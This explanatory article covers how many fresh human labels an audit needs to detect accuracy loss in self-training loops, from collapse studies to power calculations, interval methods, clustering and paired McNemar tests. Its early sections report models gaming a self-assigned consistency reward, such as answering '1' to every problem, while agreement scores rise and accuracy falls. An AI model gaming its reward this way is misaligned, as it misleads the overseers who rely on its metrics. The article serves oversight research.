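# How large a fresh human audit must be to catch degradation in a self-training loop

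## What does a self-training loop need a human audit for?

Self-training tries to improve a machine-learning model with data that the model itself has produced or judged, instead of answers that people have checked. Engineers use it because checked answers are expensive, and because few people can supply them for hard enough problems. It often works, but it can also make a model worse while the scores computed during training hold steady or rise, because the model being trained also produces those scores. A human audit checks for this independently of the model. People mark a small new sample of the model's answers right or wrong and compare the result with the accuracy of an earlier version. How small the sample can be depends a good deal on the kind of damage the audit has to catch.

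### How an error becomes training data

Each pass through the loop is called a round and has four steps, none of which requires anyone to know the right answers. The model generates answers to a batch of questions. A rule scores the answers or filters some out. A training step makes the surviving answers more likely. The updated model then replaces the old one for the next round.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) built a simple self-training loop for mathematics in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Their model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded outputs more probable.

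Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, which is 408, and 18 of the 32 solutions drop a carry and end in 308. The other 14 are right. The majority answer is 308, so the 18 wrong solutions collect the full reward and the 14 right ones get nothing. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how far a round can push this. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version. The best the model can do against that reward is to raise p to

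p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1 and p = 18/32, or 56%, one fully optimised round raises the wrong answer's share to 78%, and a second raises it to 90%. Over the two rounds, agreement, which is all the loop measures, rises from 56% to 90%, while accuracy on this problem falls from 44% to about 10%. Real training steps produce smaller shifts in the same direction.

He et al. also trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement. On 22 problems, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

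### Sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues ran their loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. They measured accuracy on three sets of contest problems not used in training. For the first few hundred steps, accuracy rose about as fast as in a comparison run that used the true answers. It peaked between 400 and 600 steps, at roughly double the starting level, then collapsed just as the self-assigned reward jumped. By step 1,200 the model was answering "1" to every problem, along with some incoherent text. Giving the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward because the model's answers are then perfectly consistent with each other.

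A collapsed model may still keep some of its skill. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. That answer got full marks because all the model's other attempts had also ended in 0.

Tuning does not seem to prevent degradation. He and colleagues adjusted four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every combination eventually degraded. Their most stable recipe lasted about 1,000 steps. But the number of training problems mattered a lot. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more did not.

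*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this dependence to the model parameters that all the problems share. With N problems in training, reinforcement of each problem's current answer gets 1/N of the training signal, but a parameter that shifts every answer the same way (towards a formatting habit, say, or a favourite number) receives signal from all N. When N is small, each problem settles on its own answer before this shared drift becomes large. A larger N gives the drift time to grow, and because the drift reinforces itself, the transition is abrupt. In Ding's model, the transition occurs at an N proportional to 1/λ², up to a logarithmic correction, where λ is how strongly each answer depends on the shared parameter. The evidence beyond simulation comes from a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, in which removing the shared direction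 prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back.

An audit could catch some of this early. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the majority answers was already falling before performance dropped sharply, and that training became stable once the experimenters masked the wrong ones. Detecting that early decline requires true answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to pick a stopping point close to the peak. That is encouraging for small audits, but the damage was enormous and therefore easy to detect. A few dozen labels would expose a model that answers "1" to everything. Catching a sudden collapse in time depends mostly on how soon afterwards somebody checks.

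### Slow decline

Other loops lose a little in each round. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, took the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, and had each one write a billion tokens (word fragments) of text, train on them, and start again. They ran three rounds and tracked the average score on six standard benchmarks. When the models wrote without any opening text to continue, the averages went like this:

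| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

Two other variants, in which the models continued short snippets of real text, gave similar results. The average fell in every round, by a total of 0.9 to 2.2 points in each series. A control run suggests that the self-written text caused the decline, not the extra training. After a billion tokens of ordinary curated text, the 7B model's average rose to 60.6 and the 13B model's stayed at 65.3.

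Losses varied by benchmark. In the 7B series above, the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, dropped 3 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, dropped 0.4. Perplexity, an automatic measure of how badly a model predicts a text, did not reliably track the loss. In the first round of the 13B series, perplexity on the original training corpus improved from 9.61 to 9.32 (lower is better), while the benchmark average dropped 0.8 points. Filtering the generated text by perplexity did not produce a version that beat the starting model.

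This loop is crude, since nobody chooses the questions and nothing checks the answers. Nakamura and colleagues credit the successes reported elsewhere to pipelines that people designed with more care, and they caution that larger models might behave differently. Still, almost no affordable audit of a single round will detect a loss of half a point per round. To find it, an operator has to add up evidence over many rounds or compare the current version with a frozen baseline, an early version kept unchanged for that purpose.

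In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) argues for something close to skipping the labels and watching the model's internals instead. Zhang trained small models on text from their own previous generation and tracked their entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In five runs on simple stories, entropy had typically halved by generation 4, while visible collapse came at generation 6. The perplexity score of GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, was misleading at first. It improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over two generations but had reached 208 by the tenth.

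However, this early warning is weaker than it first appears. Zhang counts a collapse as visible only when perplexity exceeds five times its best value. In the GPT-2 run, perplexity had already doubled from its low by generation 4, when entropy first fell below half its starting level. In another GPT-2 run, with 10% real text mixed in, entropy fell below half by generation 2 and no collapse followed. An operator who trusted entropy in that run would have stopped a loop that was more or less fine. Entropy is worth monitoring because it takes no extra effort, but someone still has to check whether the answers are right.

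Zhang's results also suggest that degradation is harder to repair when it is caught late. In one of the story runs, a light repair with 0.5% real data brought the generation-4 model to a perplexity of 57, but the generation-8 model only to 124.

### When the loop can correct itself

There are also serious arguments that self-training can help. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) gives an exact analysis of a simple case, linear regression with more parameters than data points. The first model fits noisy labels, and each later model fits its predecessor's predictions on new inputs. Each refit removes some of the original noise and some of the signal, but the noise disappears faster if the signal lies along one strong direction in the data.

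If one direction has 25 times the variance of any other, and there are twice as many parameters as data points, each fit keeps 25/26 of the signal, while the inherited noise error halves with every refit (fresh sampling error adds a little back). After ten fits about two-thirds of the signal remains, and after thirty less than a third. The total error can therefore fall at first and rise later, in which case there is a best round to stop at. Wu and colleagues give a way to estimate that round from the data, without a human audit. *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, the conference version by Wu, Yang and Sun, reports the same pattern in neural networks. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, drawn afresh each round, and noise only in the very first labels.

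*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger claim, that a model which filters its own outputs by confidence can avoid collapse even when no real data enters the loop. In their analysis, errors grow exponentially without such a filter or enough real data. But a confidence filter can only remove errors that come with low confidence, so it would keep the 308 in the multiplication example, which has 90% confidence.

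When a self-training loop uses an outside verifier, the results depend on how good the verifier is. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows in linear regression that filtering can bring early gains by reducing random error, but that in the long run the model converges on what the verifier treats as correct, including any bias. Results were better in a study by He and colleagues, which used a task where checking is far easier than solving: arithmetic puzzles that ask for an expression equal to a target number. A model that graded its own solutions kept improving, although its grading got worse for a while around step 200.

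*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) most directly challenges the gloomy view. The researchers compared the parameter update from majority voting with the update that true answers would have produced, on five models. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two pointed in the same direction. They attribute this to each training step summing over many problems, so that the effects of wrong labels cancel out if their errors are unrelated. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels preserved the direction, but flipping the same share by a rule common to all problems destroyed it. The run with true answers still finished ahead on new problems, and Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where errors are shared, as with a widespread misconception.

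This fits Ding's account better than the titles suggest, since Ding's collapse occurs when there is a shared push. The optimistic results all depend on some condition about the errors or whatever checks them, such as the errors being unrelated, the model being unsure of them, or the verifier having no bias. An operator cannot confirm any of these conditions from the agreement rate, so a person has to look at the answers.

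### What an audit measures

An audit estimates how often the current version would answer correctly across all the inputs the operator cares about. Nobody can mark all of those answers, so auditors mark a sample, which has to be random. If they take the first 200 questions in a log, or the ones that users complained about, they learn little about the rest.

The sample also has to be fresh, meaning that its items are newly drawn and the loop has not yet used them. Training may have changed the model's answers to its own training questions in ways that do not carry over to others. Items that helped to select a version are biased too, because they tend to flatter the version that won. (Using the same audit items again in later rounds creates a related problem.)

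Even a perfect random sample varies by chance, so a low score does not prove a decline. Statisticians therefore start by assuming that accuracy has not fallen (the null hypothesis) and raise an alarm only if the sample would be surprising under that assumption. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of raising an alarm when accuracy has not fallen. Power is the probability of catching a real drop of a stated size. A stricter alarm rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more real drops. For a given test, the usual way to reduce both errors is to collect more labels.

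One example will serve throughout. A model was right on 90% of inputs, and after a round of self-training it is right on 85%. The two versions compare as follows:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 83% | 7% | 90% |
| Old version wrong | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

The round has changed 7% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The operator doesn't see these percentages. They buy 200 fresh labels per round and run a one-sided test for declines, accepting a 5% false-alarm rate and aiming for 80% power.

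Suppose the operator knows that the old accuracy was exactly 90%. An unchanged model would get about 20 of the 200 answers wrong, and the degraded one about 30. Luck alone often moves such counts by four or five. To keep false alarms under 5%, the operator must raise the alarm only at 28 or more wrong answers. An unchanged model reaches that threshold about 4% of the time and the degraded model about 68%, so this audit would miss the five-point drop in nearly one round out of three.

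## How many labels does one audit need to detect a given drop in accuracy?

An audit of 200 labels misses the drop nearly one time in three. Cutting that to one in five takes about 250 labels if the operator knows that the old accuracy was exactly 90%. If the 90% is only an estimate from an earlier audit of the same size, it takes about 540. Small samples and related groups of questions can raise the requirement well above that. The operator also has to decide whether to prove that accuracy dropped or that it didn't, because these need different tests.

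### When the old accuracy is known

The old accuracy is p₀, the new one is p₁, and the drop between them is δ. If a model's true accuracy is p and people mark n randomly chosen answers, the share they mark right will vary around p. The typical size of that variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). With enough labels, the results follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), so 5% of them fall more than 1.645 standard errors below p and 20% fall more than 0.842 standard errors above it.

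The operator raises the alarm when the observed accuracy falls below some line. To keep false alarms at 5%, the line must sit 1.645 standard errors below p₀. To catch the degraded model 80% of the time, it must also sit 0.842 standard errors above p₁. One line can do both if the two distances add up to δ, and solving that for n gives

n = [1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / δ²

In the example, the square roots are 0.300 and 0.357, so the bracket comes to 0.493 + 0.301 = 0.794. Squaring that gives 0.630, and dividing by 0.05² gives 252 labels. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, derives a sample size the same way for a factory's share of defective parts.

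Higher power or a lower false-alarm rate requires more labels. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, and the audit then needs about 360 labels. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead replaces 1.645 with 2.326, and the audit then needs about 400.

The figure of 252 labels uses a bell-curve approximation, and exact binomial probabilities add 10 to 20 labels. The alarm threshold has to be a whole number of wrong answers, so power rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as labels are added, and one extra label can lower it slightly. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on how to specify a corpus and its evaluation set, requires 80% power at the chosen size and at the next nine sizes, to avoid choosing a size that reaches 80% only at a temporary peak.

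### When the old accuracy is an estimate

The baseline usually comes from a previous audit, which has sampling error too. Suppose the operator measured 90% accuracy on 200 labels last round and treats that figure as exact. If the new audit is the same size, the difference between the two results has a standard error √2 times that of one result alone, so a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms will give about 12%.

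For two independent samples of n labels each, the two sources of noise add up:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)²·[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / δ²

That is 6.18 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 538 labels for each version. A common variant, which pools the two samples to estimate the noise, gives 540. If the operator audits every round, each audit can serve as the baseline for the next, so each round needs about 540 new labels instead of 1,080.

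An operator can also label a large baseline sample once and reuse it. With 1,000 labels on the old version, 400 or slightly fewer on the new one are enough, but any chance error in the baseline carries over into every later comparison. Giving both versions the same questions usually saves more labels, because most questions are easy for both or hard for both.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the starting accuracy, since p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) gives a requirement of about 1,600 samples on each side to detect a five-point difference near 50%. It uses a two-sided test, which requires somewhat more samples, but most of the gap between 540 and 1,600 comes from the difference in starting accuracy.

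### The smallest drop an audit can detect

Most operators have a budget and want to know the smallest drop they can detect with it. Solving the same formulas for δ gives this minimum detectable drop, in percentage points. In each cell, the first number assumes a known baseline, and the second assumes a baseline estimated from a sample as large as the audit.

| Labels | Baseline 70% | Baseline 90% | Baseline 97% |
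|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.6 / 23.8 | 11.9 / 19.1 | 7.6 / 14.7 |
| 100 | 11.7 / 16.8 | 8.2 / 12.8 | 5.1 / 9.2 |
| 200 | 8.2 / 11.8 | 5.7 / 8.6 | 3.4 / 5.8 |
| 500 | 5.2 / 7.4 | 3.5 / 5.2 | 2.1 / 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 / 5.2 | 2.4 / 3.6 | 1.4 / 2.2 |

So 200 labels will reliably reveal a fall of 5.7 points from a known 90%, or 8.6 points from an estimated one. (The top-right cell is too optimistic, as the next part explains.)

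The detectable drop shrinks slowly down the table because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting a drop half as large means halving the standard error, which takes about four times as many labels. In the example, the factor is a little under four because the estimate is slightly less noisy at 87.5% accuracy than at 85%. A 2.5-point drop from a known 90% takes about 950 labels to detect. A half-point drop, roughly what Nakamura and colleagues saw per round in their self-training loops, would take about 22,600.

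The same arithmetic applies to human evaluation of machine translation. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) simulated how many human ratings it takes to separate two English-to-French systems on a 100-point scale. A one-point difference took 3,434 ratings, and a half-point difference took 12,498. They call this growth exponential, but it follows the square law. They conclude that some differences between good systems will have to stay unknown, which seems right for self-training too.

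People often plan an audit around a chosen error margin, but an audit planned this way has too few labels to reliably detect a drop the same size as the margin. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) includes a table showing that, at 90% accuracy, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points takes about 145 labels. If accuracy fell by five points, an audit of that size would produce an interval that excludes the old 90% only about half the time.

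Underpowered audits also tend to exaggerate the drops they detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for language research in general. Suppose accuracy has fallen by 2 points, to 88%. The 200-label audit raises the alarm at 28 or more wrong answers, which happens about 22% of the time, and the observed drop is then always at least 4 points. An operator who takes that number at face value will think the round lowered accuracy at least twice as much as it did.

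Card and colleagues also surveyed human ratings in papers from a 2019 conference. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer and only 18% used more than 200, so the audit in the example is already large by the standards of that field. They suggest planning by simulation: generate many artificial samples with an assumed drop, run the intended test on each, and count how often it detects the drop. Software now exists for this, such as the sk-power library that Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) present in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*

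### Where the bell curve fails

The normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, works poorly in small ones, particularly when accuracy is high. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even at 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

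The usual method estimates the standard error from the same few answers it uses to estimate accuracy. A sample that happens to contain too few mistakes makes accuracy look high and the standard error look small, so the interval is both centered too high and too narrow. If every answer in the sample is right, the interval has zero width. Anglin found that at high accuracies and with fewer than 50 labels, the usual 95% interval often contains the true accuracy less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less.

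Suppose auditors mark 50 answers and find 48 right. Four methods give these 95% intervals for the model's accuracy:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 90.6% to 101.4% |
| Wilson | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 86.3% to 99.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 86.5% to 98.8% |

The normal approximation gives an impossible upper limit of 101.4%, but its lower limit does more harm. It would lead an operator to conclude that the model's accuracy is still above 90%, which the other methods do not support.

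The Wilson interval contains every accuracy that would make the observed result unsurprising, with the noise calculated separately for each candidate accuracy. Clopper–Pearson does the same with exact binomial probabilities. Its coverage never falls below the stated confidence, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian method treats all accuracies as equally likely at first, updates on the labels and reports the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Arawjo (2026) also chose Wilson for single proportions in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, after simulating evaluations with at most 100 items. Both advise against the bootstrap (resampling the data many times to estimate how much the result varies), which many people use when they distrust the bell curve.

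Bayesian methods can also give the probability that accuracy is now below 90%, which is what an operator would most like to know. After 28 wrong answers in 200, a uniform prior gives 97%. That figure deserves some suspicion, because a uniform prior makes accuracy below 90% nine times as likely as accuracy above it before anyone has marked an answer. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a flat prior so that the data determine the error bars, which is reasonable for an interval. For a probability of decline, an operator with good evidence that the last version scored 90% should include that evidence in the prior.

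For an audit of 200 labels, choosing the normal or the Wilson interval changes the endpoints by less than one percentage point at 85% accuracy. With 170 answers right, the normal interval runs from 80.1% to 89.9% and the Wilson interval from 79.4% to 89.3%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions. The choice matters more when the operator splits the 200 labels among several topics or when the model is very accurate.

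For 50 labels and a 97% baseline, the normal approximation sets the alarm at 4 wrong answers, but an unchanged model gets at least that many wrong 6.3% of the time. Keeping false alarms within the 5% limit requires raising the threshold to 5 wrong answers, which raises the minimum detectable drop from the table's 7.6 points to about 10.

### Questions that come in groups

So far we have counted each label as a separate piece of evidence, but audit questions often come in groups, such as ten questions about one document or a day's messages from one user. If the model misreads the document, it may get all ten questions wrong, and the ten labels then provide little more evidence than one would.

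Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. For every pair of questions in the same group, the method multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average and adds the product to the variance. If questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

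For planning, survey statisticians use a simpler quantity called the design effect. If each group contributes m questions, and r is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between groups, then n labels are worth n divided by

1 + (m − 1)·r

Suppose the operator's 200 labels cover ten questions from each of 20 users, and r is 0.1, the level Anglin used to simulate a good classifier. The design effect is 1.9, so the audit is worth 105 labels, and its minimum detectable drop from a known 90% goes from 5.7 points to about 8. Getting back to 80% power for the five-point drop takes about 480 labels from 48 users. More labels from the same 20 users would never be enough. However many questions the auditors mark, 20 users are worth at most 20/0.1 = 200 independent labels, and the test needs about 250. (The exception is an operator who has only those 20 users and doesn't care about any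 others.)

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how severe this gets with real data. A small mathematics model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school problem by changing names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much the score varied from draw to draw:

| How the 100 problems were chosen | Standard deviation of the score | How often a naive 95% interval was right |
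|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

Here r was about 0.74, which makes ten variants of each of ten templates equivalent to roughly 13 independent problems. For the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 software repositories, r was much lower, around 0.04. Qiu estimates that 40 of these tasks from two repositories were equivalent to about 26 drawn at random.

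The design effect dates from the 1960s, and Qiu tested whether an operator can predict it in advance. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on 15 other questions implied that concentrating the audit on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured figure was 3.52 (both are medians over 20 splits of the data). The prediction has to allow for drawing a large share of a limited pool of sources. Without that allowance, it was off by 13% to 35% across the two benchmarks.

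A self-training loop with regular audits needs no separate pilots, since each audit yields an estimate of r for the next. A cautious operator might not rely too heavily on that estimate, because r depends on the model and benchmark, and retraining changes the model. If a round damages whole topics at once, as Ding's account of shared parameters suggests, answers within a topic will fail together more often and r will rise. Using last round's value would then overstate the new audit's precision.

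Correcting the interval afterwards is hard when there are few groups. In Qiu's data, resampling whole templates from the evaluated set gave intervals that contained the true accuracy 85% of the time with ten templates. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were too small in small samples, and got good results only from a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group. Anglin later got roughly correct coverage with a simpler method, which puts the reduced sample size into a Wilson or similar interval and widens it further according to the number of groups. The easiest solution is to take one question per source where possible, since m is then 1 and the interval needs no correction for grouping.

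The same reasoning applies to repeated answers. Miller suggests letting a model answer each question several times to average out its randomness. This is good advice when a computer scores the answers, but when a person does, marking a second answer to an old question uses up a label that could have gone to a new one. If questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, marking two answers to each of 100 questions gives an accuracy estimate with one-third more variance than marking one answer to each of 200.

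### Fallen, held steady or risen

An operator may want to know whether accuracy has fallen, whether any fall is small enough to accept, or whether accuracy has risen. Each question has its own test because each requires evidence for a different claim.

The alarm test used so far assumes that accuracy has not fallen unless the data show that it has. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that have been compressed or sped up, uses the same assumption. A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy has fallen by at least the tolerance ε, and the new version passes only if the data rule this out. An improvement test assumes that accuracy has not risen unless the data show that it has.

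Take 200 labels, a known baseline of 90%, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% error rate for each test. Exact binomial calculations give these verdicts:

| Wrong answers | Has accuracy fallen? | Has it fallen by less than 5 points, if at all? | Has it risen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| 13–21 | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| 22–27 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| 28 or more | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

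An audit that finds between 22 and 27 wrong answers doesn't show whether the model has degraded, because an unchanged model produces a count in that range 31% of the time and the degraded one 27% of the time.

Suppose the auditors find 26 wrong answers, too few to trigger the alarm. A 90% Wilson interval puts the new accuracy between 82.6% and 90.4%, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight gain to a loss of seven points. A model with 85% accuracy is 1.8 times as likely to produce exactly 26 errors as one with 90%, so the evidence favors a five-point drop, but not strongly enough to set off the alarm. Reporting only that the round caused no significant drop would therefore be misleading. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result is consistent with equivalence but also with a sample that was too small.

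Treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that accuracy has held also rewards small audits. With 20 labels, the alarm goes off at 5 or more wrong answers, and the audit misses the degraded model 83% of the time. An operator who keeps training until an alarm goes off can therefore train for longer by buying fewer labels. Under a non-inferiority rule, buying fewer labels makes it harder to continue.

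Non-inferiority tests come from medicine, where a cheaper or gentler treatment may be worth having if it works nearly as well as the old one. The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives guidance on when to use them in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses the method to compare a model's accuracy across groups of people, and cites a trial of shorter and lower-dose amoxicillin treatment for children with pneumonia. The trial's tolerance was 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. Because the whole interval was below 8, the investigators could accept the reduced treatment as non-inferior.

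An operator has to choose the tolerated drop in accuracy before working out how many labels the audit needs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, set its margin at 2 points of accuracy before seeing the data. It chose 2 points because that was the smallest difference its 2,000 items could detect, and it advises users to pick a smaller margin if errors are serious for them. That is good advice, and it probably applies to operators of self-training loops too, because a tolerance based on what the audit can detect becomes looser as the audit gets worse.

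Showing that a model has held steady takes about as many labels as detecting a drop, provided its accuracy hasn't changed. With a 5-point tolerance, an audit needs about 280 labels to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing. If accuracy has slipped by 2 points, which is acceptable, the model is only 3 points from the limit and the audit needs about 820 labels. *KinyaMed* shows a similar effect in its plan to test whether recall (the share of relevant cases a system finds) exceeds 91%. The test needs 145 cases if true recall is 97%, 365 if it is 95%, and 1,535 if it is 93%.

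A large audit can trigger the alarm for a model that also passes the non-inferiority test. With 2,000 labels, 223 to 273 wrong answers would show both that accuracy has fallen and that it has fallen by less than 5 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found this pattern in four of its 12 models, whose scores in the two languages differed significantly but by no more than 4.8 points, within a tolerance of 10. Whether to continue training then depends on the tolerance and on what the round was supposed to achieve. If self-training is meant to improve the model, the operator should want the model to pass the improvement test at some stage. That is hard with 200 labels, because the model can get at most 12 wrong, which is 94% accuracy.

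When an audit ends in the undecided band, the operator can follow the example of *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reports the tightest margin its data support instead of a bare pass or fail. After 26 wrong answers in 200, the operator would write that accuracy has fallen by at most 7.4 points, with 95% confidence. Someone who can tolerate a 10-point drop could then continue, while someone who can tolerate only 5 points would need to collect more labels and use a test that allows for the extra look at the data.

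## How much does it help to compare two versions of the model on the same items?

If 200 labels leave the result undecided, an operator who has kept the old version may not need to buy more. Running both versions on the same new questions cuts the requirement in the example from about 540 labels to about 216. If a computer can tell whether two answers are the same, people need to mark only the questions on which the versions differ, perhaps 26 of the 216. Both savings depend on how many answers the round of training changed, and the second doesn't apply to free text.

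### Discordant pairs

Suppose both versions answer 216 fresh questions. Both will be right on about 179 and both wrong on about 17, and these questions don't affect the difference in accuracy. The old version alone will be right on about 15, and the new version alone on about 4, so the difference is (15 − 4)/216, or about 5 points. All the evidence about the change comes from the 19 or 20 questions that exactly one version gets right, which statisticians call discordant pairs.

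Testing both versions on the same questions helps because much of the noise in an audit comes from which questions are sampled. With separate samples, the version that happens to get harder questions looks worse than it is. When both versions answer the same questions, a hard sample lowers both scores and hardly changes the difference. An operator who knows that the old version's accuracy is exactly 90% still can't tell whether today's sample is unusually hard, so the paired audit needs fewer questions than even the 252 for a known baseline.

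The standard test for such data is McNemar's, from 1947. If accuracy has not changed, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either version, so the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided against the new version. With 20 discordant pairs, a split of 15 to 5 or worse has a probability of 2.1%, so the operator raises the alarm. A split of 14 to 6 or worse has a probability of 5.8%, which is slightly too high to raise it.

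Kübler and colleagues used this test to check compressed models and showed that it can detect small drops in score. A version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with compressed working memory scored 0.29 points below the original on about 20,000 questions. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 0.49 points, making the drop look like noise, but the paired standard error was 0.14 points. Pooled over all the benchmarks, McNemar's test gave a p-value of 2.5%.

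### How many shared questions

To work out the sample size, give each question a score of 1 if only the old version is right, −1 if only the new one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the drop δ. If d is the share of questions that are discordant, the variance of the score is d − δ², and the formula from the previous section becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)²·(d − δ²) / δ²

In the example, that is 6.18 × (0.09 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or 216 questions.

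This is a bell-curve approximation, which may be inaccurate with only about 20 discordant pairs. The exact version of McNemar's test guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate but, like the Clopper–Pearson interval, is conservative. With 216 questions and 9% of them discordant, its false-alarm rate is only about 3%, and it detects the five-point drop 76% of the time rather than the approximation's 80%.

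A small adjustment recovers most of the loss. The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the split that actually occurred. For 14 to 6, this lowers the p-value from 5.8% to 3.9%, enough for an alarm. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The mid-p test has no formal guarantee, but it never exceeded the 5% limit in any of them. They advise against ever using the exact version. Binomial calculations for the running example support the mid-p test too, with a false-alarm rate of 4.9% at 216 questions and these chances of catching the drop:

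| Shared questions | Exact test | Mid-p test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72% | 79% |
| 216 | 76% | 81% |
| 240 | 80% | 85% |

So the operator's usual 200 questions are very nearly enough when both versions answer them. Without that pairing, an audit of 200 questions detects the drop 68% of the time against a known baseline, and only about 45% of the time against a baseline from a separate audit of 200.

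A small audit may produce too few discordant pairs for any result to be significant, however bad the new version is. A two-sided exact test at the 5% level needs at least six. Five pairs that all favor the same version give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, while six give 3.1%. A one-sided test needs at least five.

This limit undermined an experiment in *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026). The experiment tested whether a language model could improve its answers to 60 school mathematics problems by replacing those that looked unreliable. Only four answers were wrong to begin with, so even a perfect method would have produced only four discordant pairs and a p-value of 12.5%. In the running example, an audit of 50 questions would contain fewer than five discordant pairs 53% of the time, and the one-sided exact test could not then raise an alarm.

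### The saving depends on how much the answers changed

When a model's score drops five points, the two versions might differ on 5% of questions, all for the worse, or on 15%, with 10% worse and 5% better. Detecting the drop takes three times as many questions in the second case, because the improvements cancel part of the loss and add noise.

| Only old version right | Only new version right | Shared questions needed |
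|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 117 |
| 7% | 2% | 216 |
| 10% | 5% | 365 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 538 |

In the last row, the two versions make mistakes independently, so pairing doesn't reduce the requirement, which is 538, the same as for separate samples.

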